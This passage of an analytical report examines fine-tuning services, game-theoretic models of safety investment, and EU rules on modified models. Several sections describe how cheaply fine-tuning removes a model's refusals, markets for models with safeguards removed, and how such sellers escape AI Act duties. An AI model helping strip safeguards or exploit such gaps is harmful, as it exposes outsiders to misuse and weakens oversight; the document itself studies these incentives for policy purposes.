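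Under these terms, neither company promises to test a finished model for safety, though either may run unadvertised checks. Together AI has offered a safety filter for its hosted models, but customers have to turn it on by adding a line to their request, so it only helps when they are careful enough to do that.

Fireworks AI's *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* explains that restrictions come from a model's original developer and that Fireworks adds none of its own. This policy makes sense for an unmodified model, but Fireworks also sells fine-tuning, which can weaken those restrictions. Fireworks AI's *Custom Models* also invites customers to upload models from Hugging Face, where many models have had their safeguards removed.

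All three companies prohibit harmful uses. Fireworks bans anything that promotes violence or hatred, is fraudulent, or may otherwise be "harmful or objectionable" in the company's opinion, according to *Acceptable Use Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a firm that monitors terms of service. Thinking Machines' terms contain almost the same wording. ConductAtlas found clauses of the same type at 286 of the 352 platforms it follows, so the wording probably had little to do with fine-tuning.

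A ban also has little effect unless somebody enforces it, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that enforcement of such policies is uneven across digital services. Together AI's terms forbid customers to send it financial or medical information "of any nature". Read literally, that would stop a clinic or a bank from training a useful model there. Together AI presumably makes separate agreements with such customers or doesn't apply the rule literally.

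Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets a more specific rule for model parameters that the company makes available itself. It forbids customers to disable or remove a model's protective measures in order to do something else that the policy prohibits, such as writing malicious code. A moderation team could therefore remove a model's refusals in order to produce test data for a filter, provided that its use broke no other rule. The ban doesn't cover accidental damage to the protective measures. The policy requires firms that offer these models to the public to disclose any "known material limitations or risks", but a firm that never tests its model has fewer known risks to disclose.

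Even a service that wanted to block dangerous models would have less power over open-weight ones. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) explains that customers can use OpenAI's fine-tuned models only through OpenAI, but can download models trained on Together AI and run them anywhere. Together AI's *Train & improve high-quality, fast models* advertises this as a benefit and promises models that are "100% yours". Once a customer has downloaded a model, the service can't monitor or withdraw it, so its only chance to intervene is to test the model beforehand.

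A blocked customer can also take its data to a competitor. Together AI's *Fine-tuning quickstart* puts an example job, from preparing the data to comparing the finished model with the original, at 20 to 40 minutes. If four out of five customers with harmful models went to another service, the check in the example would prevent $10 of expected harm per job instead of $50. That would still leave society $2.50 better off per job. The service that ran the check would avoid its share of the full $50, but it would lose the blocked customers' business.

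Competition affects m as well. When OpenAI or Microsoft wrongly blocked a fine-tuned GPT-4o, the customer couldn't get one from an independent service, so it had a reason to fix its data and resubmit. Several services can fine-tune the same Qwen model, and a customer wrongly blocked by one may switch to another for good. This could explain why the published checks are at the two companies that sold OpenAI's models. But those companies also run the finished models and have reputations to protect, and Microsoft attributes its checks to its own responsible AI standard. With so few services to compare, it is impossible to tell how much each reason matters.

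### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service in which it ran these checks. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Training ends for everyone else in January 2027. Finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026, and recommended newer, unmodified models as replacements.

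OpenAI emailed customers to explain why it was ending self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company as saying that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats". OpenAI added that writing better instructions had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that fewer customers needed the service. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for working with unmodified models, but the quotation is OpenAI's own.

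Customers had other theories. One, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that it was short of computing power. Neither offered evidence. But Databricks, a data company, also retired a managed fine-tuning service, in August 2026, which fits the explanation that demand for such services has changed.

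There is no good evidence that OpenAI closed the service for safety reasons. The company reserves the right to retire models faster than usual when safety requires it, but here it gave active customers eight months to keep training. The cost of the checks is not an obvious explanation either. With the invented figures above, a service that checks every job makes money if the average job earns more than about $0.51 in profit. That calculation leaves out the cost of staff to maintain the checks and answer complaints. Staff costs may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI has published nothing about them.

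Customers who stay until January will have to do more of their own testing. In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI tells them to set up evaluations before training and links to its own evaluation tool. The company has scheduled that tool to shut down on 30 November 2026, five weeks before training ends, and has directed its users to another product, Promptfoo.

### Where the demand goes

Some former customers will do what OpenAI recommends and give written instructions to a newer model. This is probably good for safety behaviour, because instructions don't change the model's parameters, so a firm can't accidentally erase what the developer trained into the model. A firm can still write a bad instruction, as Petrova and Burden showed with their sales prompts.

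These customers also come under a newer kind of monitoring when they use GPT-5 or later models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, software sorts requests to those models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets an error and a warning, and loses access if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single user of a customer's app. The restrictions on individual users currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they wouldn't affect the travel agency's chatbot. The models that customers could still fine-tune in 2026, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, predate GPT-5, so this system doesn't cover them.

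Other firms will continue to fine-tune. Sawers reports that Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning through their own clouds, Google for its Gemini models and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. These models are closed, so the companies involved can keep control of them after training. Firms can also turn to open-weight models. The fine-tuning service Tinker became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). That was five months before OpenAI turned new customers away.

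The best evidence of demand for customised open models comes from Fireworks AI. In July 2026, its *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026) announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion, five times the figure a year earlier. The company was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, up from 15 trillion, and 95% of the tokens it served came from "specialized" models. Its customers include the insurer Geico and the financial firm Revolut.

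These figures show that a company can build a very large business on customised models without adding content restrictions of its own. They come from a press release aimed at investors and customers, which doesn't define "specialized". They aren't evidence that OpenAI's former customers moved to Fireworks, because the announcement came only ten weeks after the closure began and most of the growth must have happened earlier.

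The revenue figure also gives a rough idea of what a blocked customer might be worth. Fireworks earns about $1 billion a year from roughly 40 trillion tokens a day, so a customer that uses a billion tokens a day brings in about $25,000 a year on average. If only 4% of that were profit, losing the customer would cost Fireworks $1,000 a year. With m at $1,000, the check in the invented example pays for itself only if the service bears more than 41% of the harm.

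The number of firms that fine-tune models may nevertheless fall. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks the industry has split in two. Voss argues that a few companies with specialist teams train models more than ever, using data from their own products, while everyone else works on the instructions and software around an unmodified model. If Voss is right, accidental damage should become rarer among small firms like the travel agency. The companies that still train models would be better able to test them, but many would train them on their own computers, where no fine-tuning service could check the result.

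## Economic models of who pays for safety

A fine-tuning service that bears little of the harm from its customers' models has little reason to check them. Developers and downstream firms have the same weak incentive, and each can also rely on the other. A developer may spend less on safety training if it expects downstream firms to add their own, and they may add less if the developer has already done a lot. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, which predicts what each party would do if it pursued its own interest and expected the others to do the same. The results are derived from assumptions, not measured, so they are only as reliable as those assumptions. Two recent analyses disagree about whether a weak safety rule can make products less safe.

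### The fine-tuning game

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) sets out the basic game between a developer and a downstream firm. They first agree how to split the revenue from a finished product, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. The developer then pays to improve its general-purpose model, and the downstream firm pays to improve it further and brings it to market.

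A developer that could dictate the split would sometimes leave the downstream firm a share. If improvements cost the downstream firm half as much as they cost the developer, the developer's best share is two thirds, because the remaining third gives the downstream firm a reason to improve the product, which earns money for both. Downstream firms can be contributors, which improve the model; free-riders, which sell it as it is; or abstainers, which decline the deal. A travel agency that puts an unmodified model on its website is a free-rider.

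In this first version, the firms invest in performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator that can set a minimum safety level, called a floor, for one or both firms.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

In the simplest version, safety is all that matters. Let x be the safety that the developer adds and y the safety that the downstream firm adds, so the finished product has safety x + y. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ. The firms' costs are c₀x² and c₁y², so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The payoffs are:

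developer: δr(x + y) − c₀x²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)r(x + y) − c₁y²

The downstream firm moves last. At the margin, a unit of safety earns it (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁y, so it stops at y = (1 − δ)r / 2c₁. This amount doesn't depend on x, the amount of safety the developer has already added. By the same reasoning, the developer stops at x = δr / 2c₀.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.5, and earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

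A regulator now requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4, and holds only the downstream firm responsible. The product already exceeds this floor, but the rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the rule, the downstream firm would still add only 0.25, and the developer's income would fall to 0.125. The rule forces the downstream firm to add the full 0.4, which costs it 0.16 and leaves it a profit of 0.04, still better than abandoning the product. The developer then collects 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

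A developer that does nothing saves 0.0625 and bears half of the fall in revenue. It is better off doing nothing if the floor is above 0.375. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduce safety, while lower floors have no effect. The table gives the outcome under several rules, all with an equal split.

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
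|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Downstream floor of 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer floor of 0.5, downstream floor of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

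Laufer and colleagues prove that, under any fixed split that gives both firms some revenue, some floor just below the level the firms would have reached anyway lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue. With the numbers above, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer keeps 20%, and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if the developer keeps 80%.

In the paper's worked example, a safety floor changes how the two firms divide the money much more than it changes the safety of the product. The regulator announces a floor of 0.49, and the firms then negotiate the split. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the developer's share of revenue rises from 50% to about 88%, and the downstream firm's profit falls to zero.

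The result still holds when firms invest in both performance and safety. Laufer and colleagues solved nearly 50,000 such games by computer and again found that safety floors just below the unregulated level could backfire. In some examples where only the downstream firm faced a floor, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the downstream firm.

A regulator that knew how safe products already were could avoid the problem by setting the floor higher. But nobody measures chatbot safety on a single agreed scale, so a regulator might well set the floor in the harmful range without realising it. The problem arises only if the developer shares in the downstream firm's revenue. A developer that gives away an open-weight model and earns nothing from the travel agency has a δ of zero. In this game it already invests nothing in safety, so a rule for the agency can't cause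 it to invest less.

### Why floors for both firms can help both

In the last row of the table, also an example from the paper, the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

A rule that forces both firms to spend more on safety can benefit them, because without it they both spend less than would be best for them. Each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the resulting revenue. If one company owned both firms, it would keep adding safety until the last unit cost as much as all the extra revenue it brought in, which happens when each firm adds 0.5.

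The two firms could promise each other to do this, but the downstream firm would have reason to break the promise. Once the developer had added 0.5, the downstream firm would do best by adding only 0.25. That would earn it 0.3125 instead of 0.25 and leave the developer with 0.125, less than it would have made with no agreement. A developer that foresaw this would not add 0.5. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that makes the promise credible. They suggest that this may be why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

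A contract with a penalty might serve the same purpose without a regulator if the firms could measure safety well enough to prove a breach. Either way, the firms benefit only because buyers in this game pay for every unit of safety. A rule against harm to outsiders, such as the mother whose daughter disappears abroad, would not bring in that revenue, so firms would have no commercial reason to welcome it.

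### One developer and several competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which a single developer supplies at least two competing downstream firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies. A chatbot reduces an agency's running costs, but it may damage the agency's reputation by giving unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. Tsoy assumes that such accidents cost the downstream firms money and that the developer bears none of the loss directly.

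Both sides can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The developer moves first and collects n examples. Each downstream firm then negotiates a fee with the developer, collects k examples of its own, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b determines how expensive accidents are (this is not the travel agency's b from earlier sections). The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful to a travel agency than data about travel.

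A firm keeps collecting data until another example costs more than it saves. If λ is the price of an example and A is the profit that a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, the firm collects

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

K is the total amount of safety data the firm wants for its model, and the firm collects whatever the developer has not supplied. In an invented example, suppose β is 1, bA is $40,000 and each example costs $4. K is then the square root of 40,000/4, which is 100. If ρ is one half, 1,296 examples from the developer are worth 36 of the firm's own, so the firm collects another 64 for $256. If the developer had collected almost nothing, the firm would have collected nearly 100. If fines made accidents four times as expensive, K would double to 200.

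Competition can increase this investment. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Customers taken from rivals are no gain to the industry as a whole, so each agency spends more on safety than it would if all of them coordinated to maximise joint profit. With five agencies selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each wants about 53% more safety data than the coordinated industry would choose.

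Having more competitors doesn't necessarily make a market safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five reduces K by about 17%, because each firm sells less and has less profit to protect. Joint profit is a low standard for judging whether firms invest enough, because it ignores harm to anyone other than the firms. Tsoy finds that counting uncompensated harm to consumers could raise or lower the best level of investment. More safety training prevents some accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper, so firms sell more of it and cause more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

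The developer may invest too little even to maximise joint profit, because its data helps every downstream firm but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If ρ is again one half and the developer captures half of each firm's gain through a flat subscription, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit, provided the firms still collect some themselves. Per-token fees, which are common for hosted models, give it even less reason to invest.

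In this case the developer's underinvestment wastes money without making the products less safe. Each agency still brings its total up to K, but each pays separately for data that the developer could have supplied to all of them once. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the developer to collect more, but each negotiates its fee alone, after the developer has decided how much to collect. If the developer has many customers, it may supply more than K by itself, and its investment then determines how safe the products are. In Tsoy's analysis, firms that use an open-weight model generally end up with less safety data, because no developer collects extra data to justify higher fees.

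Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the downstream firms to the developer, investment doesn't change, because the developer passes the cost back through higher fees. Tsoy assumes here that the developer and each firm negotiate over safety as well as price. A developer that gives its model away has no fee to raise, so liability might affect it differently.

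A floor never reduces total safety in this analysis. If the floor for downstream firms is below K, nothing changes, because they would exceed it anyway. If it is above K, they have to meet it, and the developer collects at least as much data as before. If the floor applies only to the developer, downstream firms may collect less in response, but total safety still doesn't fall. A very strict floor reduces profits and could lead downstream firms to stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market.

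### Why the two analyses disagree

According to Tsoy, the backfiring result arises because Laufer and colleagues assumed simple quadratic costs and did not directly model competition or bargaining. The cost assumption seems to matter most, because it determines how a downstream firm responds when the developer invests less.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to safety whatever the developer does. If the developer cuts its investment, the product becomes less safe and the developer loses revenue, which discourages the cut. A safety floor removes this deterrent by forcing the downstream firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's analysis, downstream firms do this without being told to, because the first examples of safety data are the most valuable and a firm with few of them has a strong reason to buy more. A weak floor therefore gives the developer no new opportunity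 to cut its investment. A single downstream firm with Tsoy's costs would do the same, so competition probably doesn't explain why the floor fails to backfire.

Which analysis is more realistic depends on whether downstream firms respond when a developer does less. No study seems to have measured this, though Han and Takahashi found that few makers of modified models mention safety in their documentation. In Tsoy's terms, those who don't mention it might have judged that the developer had already supplied more safety than they would pay for, though a simpler explanation is that they never checked.

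Both analyses assume that firms know how safe their products are and that the downstream firm's work leaves the developer's contribution intact. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples can destroy part of that contribution. The game of Laufer and colleagues can easily be adapted to include this damage. Suppose fine-tuning erases 40% of the safety that the developer adds. Each unit of safety it adds then earns it only 60% as much, so it adds 0.15 instead of 0.25, and only 0.09 survives. The finished product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Accidental damage would therefore reduce safety both by erasing some of the developer's work and by giving the developer less reason to do it. The second effect would be weaker for a developer with many customers who don't fine-tune.

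### Adding a buyer who wants fewer safeguards

Neither analysis includes anyone who would pay for a less cautious model, although Arena votes and the sale of models with their safeguards removed suggest that such people exist. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the downstream firm can only add safety to the model it receives. It would have no reason to remove safety even if it could, because less safety always means less revenue.

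Suppose the developer has added 0.25 units of safety for its ordinary customers. Another downstream firm serves buyers who pay 1 less for every unit of safety in the product. The firm keeps half of its revenue, and removing z units costs it z². Each unit removed earns it 0.5, so it keeps removing safety until the marginal cost, 2z, reaches 0.5. It therefore removes 0.25 units, the developer's entire contribution. In practice, removal is usually much cheaper than this assumes, and a seller of an altered open-weight model may not have to share its revenue with the developer.

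A weak floor works better against this firm than against an ordinary one. If the regulator required a safety of 0.2, the firm would have to keep 0.2 of the developer's 0.25 instead of removing all of it. The rule can't backfire by discouraging the firm's own investment in safety, because it wasn't making any. However, the firm has more reason to break the rule, because its customers are paying for a model without the safeguards. Both analyses assume perfect enforcement, which is much less realistic for a firm like this. The argument that floors on both firms can benefit them both also fails here, because every unit of required safety reduces this firm's revenue.

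Tsoy assumes that more safety investment never makes a model less useful. Caution and helpfulness can still conflict under this assumption. Each firm has an ideal balance between the two that minimises its total costs, and Tsoy treats training data as a way of reaching that balance more accurately. If customers start to prefer fewer refusals, the ideal balance shifts, and the firm might collect more data to train a model that is less cautious in the ways its customers like. Spending on what Tsoy calls safety could then rise while outsiders became less safe.

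Another way to add such customers to the model is to count lost sales as a cost of safety data. In the earlier case, each safety example cost $4 and the agency wanted 100 of them. If each also lost the agency $12 in sales, the total cost per example would be $16 and the agency would want only √(40,000 / 16) = 50. If the developer had already supplied the equivalent of 64, the agency would want to remove the equivalent of 14. Tsoy's formula doesn't allow this, since a firm can't collect a negative amount of data, but a real firm can remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

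In that model, competition led agencies to invest more in safety because a safer agency could take customers from its rivals. If customers prefer a chatbot that refuses less, competition would have the opposite effect, because an agency could take customers by weakening its safeguards, and rivals might have to follow. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of invented dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one in which two developers decide whether to enforce strict safeguards. If both do, they lose some lucrative but risky customers, and misuse falls sharply. If only one does, most of the high-paying borderline and malicious users go to the other. Each developer does best by loosening its own safeguards while its rival stays strict. The scenario illustrates the incentive, but its payoffs are invented, so it is not evidence of how large the incentive is.

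Training may be unable to remove some conflicts between safety and usefulness. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study a game in which an AI advises a defender and an attacker can also see the advice. They prove that helping the defender involves a fundamental trade-off as long as the advice is public. A developer in that position could not avoid the trade-off by collecting more data, but might avoid it by finding a way to advise only the defender.

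Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic harm and considers only less serious errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. For a catastrophe, the firm's own losses would be a poor guide to how much it should spend on safety. A company worth $2 million that contributed to $1 billion of damage could pay for at most 0.2% of it. Doubling a fine that the company already couldn't pay would make no difference.

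### Competition that serves the user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make a more optimistic argument about competition. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first published in 2025, they ask whether users could get what they want from several AI developers even if no developer shares the users' aims.

The main example is a doctor who consults AI models about treatments. Drug companies make the models, and each company cares about the patient's health but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose two companies each value a prescription of their own drug at 0.3 and one of their rival's at −0.3, on top of the patient's health. Both models are biased, but the biases cancel out when the companies' aims are averaged, leaving only the patient's health, which is also the doctor's aim.

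The argument requires some weighted average of the developers' aims, with no negative weights, to come close to the user's own aims, though no single developer's aims have to. In equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing its model while the others kept theirs. If ε is the largest remaining gap between the weighted average and the user's aims, the user's result in equilibrium falls short of what a perfectly aligned model would provide by at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.05 would lower the user's result by no more than 0.1.

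The proof is short if the doctor tests all the models and then picks the best one. Suppose her result is much worse than a perfectly aligned model would give her. Any of the companies could then release a perfectly aligned model, and she would choose it. She would be much better off, and since the average of the companies' aims matches hers, the companies would also be better off on average. At least one of them must therefore gain by releasing that model, so the original situation can't have been an equilibrium.

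Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible. They gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions for judging ethical scenarios, treating each version as a separate developer. The best weighted combination matched the target judgements with about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the kind of weights. Combinations of models also usually matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did. This is reasonable evidence that a varied set of models can cover a user's preferences, but weaker evidence about real companies, whose commercial interests may all bias their models in the same way. If every drug company wanted doctors to prescribe more drugs, for example, their biases would not cancel out.

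Developers in this game care about what the user does, such as which drug a doctor prescribes, but not about the revenue from being chosen. The game therefore leaves out a large part of the commercial incentive to please customers. This may not weaken the argument for users, since a developer that also earned money from being chosen would have another reason to serve the doctor well.

The guarantee covers only the user's own aims, so it does not protect other people. In the earlier example, a father wants to take his daughter abroad in secret. If every developer wants to prevent this, no weighted average of their aims will match his, and the theorem does not guarantee him any help. If one seller cares only about satisfying him, the condition holds, and competition gives him all the help that a model can provide. A single seller of models with their safeguards removed could be enough. This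 result agrees with Kireyev and Vitorino's finding that stricter developers leave risky requests to more lenient ones.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, considers many users with different aims. It compares developers that can tailor a model to each user with developers that have to offer everyone the same one, and treats open-weight models as an example of the second kind because anyone can download them. A similar condition guarantees every user a good result when models are tailored, but with a single model for everyone it allows equilibria in which users learn almost nothing useful from the models. This is because a developer may withhold information from all its users to prevent a few of them from acting on it.

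This resembles over-refusal, in which a developer that can't distinguish a security tester from an attacker refuses both. A developer that could identify its customers could help the tester without helping the attacker. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it would refuse the attacker, because attackers are users too, and competition over tailored models would serve them equally well. To protect outsiders, developers would need a reason to turn away some paying customers, and none of these analyses identifies one.

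## Legal responsibility for a modified model

A firm would have a reason to turn away some profitable customers if it had to pay for the harm they caused. The law can create such a reason, but when one firm trains a model and another changes it, a regulator or court first has to decide which of them is responsible for the result. The European AI Act, which regulates AI models and products, assigns responsibility differently from European rules on compensation for defective products. American law leaves most of the question to the courts.

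### The one-third test in the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the firm that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

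The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure compares the computing power it used with a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

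Suppose the developer of the travel agency's model trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Since the number of parameters is the same in both cases, the agency would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens, a third as many, to cross the threshold. It trained on 12 million, a millionth of that. If the agency didn't know how much computing power the original training used, it could estimate its own use at 6 × 27 billion parameters × 12 million tokens, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower of the two substitute thresholds is 17,000 times as large.

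Deliberately removing safeguards also takes far less compute than the lower threshold. The removal from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200. If a chip that performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour rents for $2 an hour, $1,200 buys about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a fortieth of that threshold. Under this test, a company could sell the altered model to the public without taking on any of a provider's duties.

The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses a third of the original computing power to change a model significantly. But a modification that uses far less can also make a significant change, as the removal of refusals shows. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

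A regulator could still try to treat someone who removes safety behaviour with little compute as a provider, by arguing that the removal significantly changed the model's systemic risk. The guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment. They also don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they exceed one third. The guidelines also allow exceptions to the separate compute threshold for defining a general-purpose model, but mention none for modifiers. A seller of altered models therefore has good reason to expect no action.

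Even a seller that became a provider would often have few duties, because they would cover only the modification and the data used for it. The seller would have to assess and reduce risks only if the original model carried systemic risk.

Below the threshold, the original developer remains the provider. The Commission shifts the systemic-risk duties for very large modifications to the modifier because the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effects, which suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If GLM-5.3 carries systemic risk, Z.ai's risk assessment would have to account for people removing the safeguards. The Act would then place the burden of deliberate removal on the developer, which earns nothing from the altered version, and not on the seller.

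The rules differ when a developer fine-tunes its own model for a customer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third test applies only to downstream firms, and that further training by the original provider or on its behalf never creates a new model. The Commission adds that when a customer fine-tunes a model over the internet, control of the parameters may determine who counts as the modifier. OpenAI keeps control of the parameters, so it probably remains responsible for its customers' versions, including any accidental damage to their safety behaviour. A service that lets customers download the fine-tuned model is harder to classify.

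### High-risk uses and the changes of 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act in July 2026. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of which affects the one-third test. One change makes the legality of some systems depend on their safeguards. Since 2 December, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards against doing so.

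The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a firm takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on such a system, substantially modifies it, or adapts another system to a high-risk use. These duties don't depend on the amount of computing power used. A bank that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to judge loan applications will have to manage the model's risks, test it and arrange for people to oversee it.

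These rules come closest to requiring anyone to look for side-effect damage and repair it, and they make the bank, which profits from the model, pay for it. But they apply only to listed uses, which include neither the travel agency's chatbot nor a model sold for general use with its refusals removed.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as lending, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. This was partly because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, only one standard had appeared by then, on quality management. A bank that wants to know how thoroughly to test a fine-tuned model has no official standard to follow.

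The Omnibus entitles the bank to help from the system's original provider. When somebody else turns a firm's system into a high-risk one, the firm is no longer that system's provider, but it must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing. The firm can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Adding that sentence is easy, so many developers may do it.

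Suppliers of models, tools and services for a high-risk system also need a written agreement with its provider about the information and access they will give. This requirement probably covers fine-tuning services. A bank negotiating such an agreement could ask for a report on the model's refusals before and after training. Thinking Machines and Together AI don't promise this report in their standard terms.

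One transitional rule could discourage companies from restoring lost safety behaviour. A high-risk system already on the market before the new rules apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Suppose a bank discovers in 2028 that an older model has lost some of its safety behaviour. If retraining counts as a significant change, fixing the fault would subject the system to all the new rules, which it would otherwise avoid.

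### Compensation for harm

The AI Act mainly regulates firms before harm occurs. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products applies afterwards, and lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) included 9 December itself by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

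Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not introduced a bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

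- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It makes the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new or different way.

Neither condition involves computing power, and the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act don't apply to liability law. A $1,200 alteration could therefore make a seller liable as a manufacturer even though the seller isn't a provider under the AI Act.

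A seller could use the first condition to argue that removing safeguards isn't a substantial modification, because the developer had foreseen it. Developers know that people remove safeguards from open-weight models, so a careful risk assessment would mention it. The argument probably wouldn't help a seller that offered the model under its own name, because the directive also counts such a seller as a manufacturer.

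Suppose the travel agency operates in Europe and its chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that she needs no visa. If she has lost only money, she can't claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. The mother whose daughter disappears abroad might claim for psychological harm if a doctor certified it. Neither the father's part in the harm nor the agency's terms of use would reduce what the agency owed her.

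She would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. The agency might reply that its chatbot only gave her husband information, which European Union law does not count as a product. Her lawyers would answer that the defect was in the software, which should have refused. Nobody knows yet how courts will decide such cases.

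The rules on evidence would help her. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the agency to disclose what it knows about the model, and must presume a defect if the agency refuses. The court must also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. An agency that never tested its chatbot therefore can't rely on the lack of evidence to protect it.

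Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The agency would find this difficult to prove, because Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Modifiers have another defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that they didn't affect. Fine-tuning can change parameters throughout a model, so the agency would struggle to identify an unaffected part. But it could ask the original model the father's question, and it would have a much better case if that model also found him two seats.

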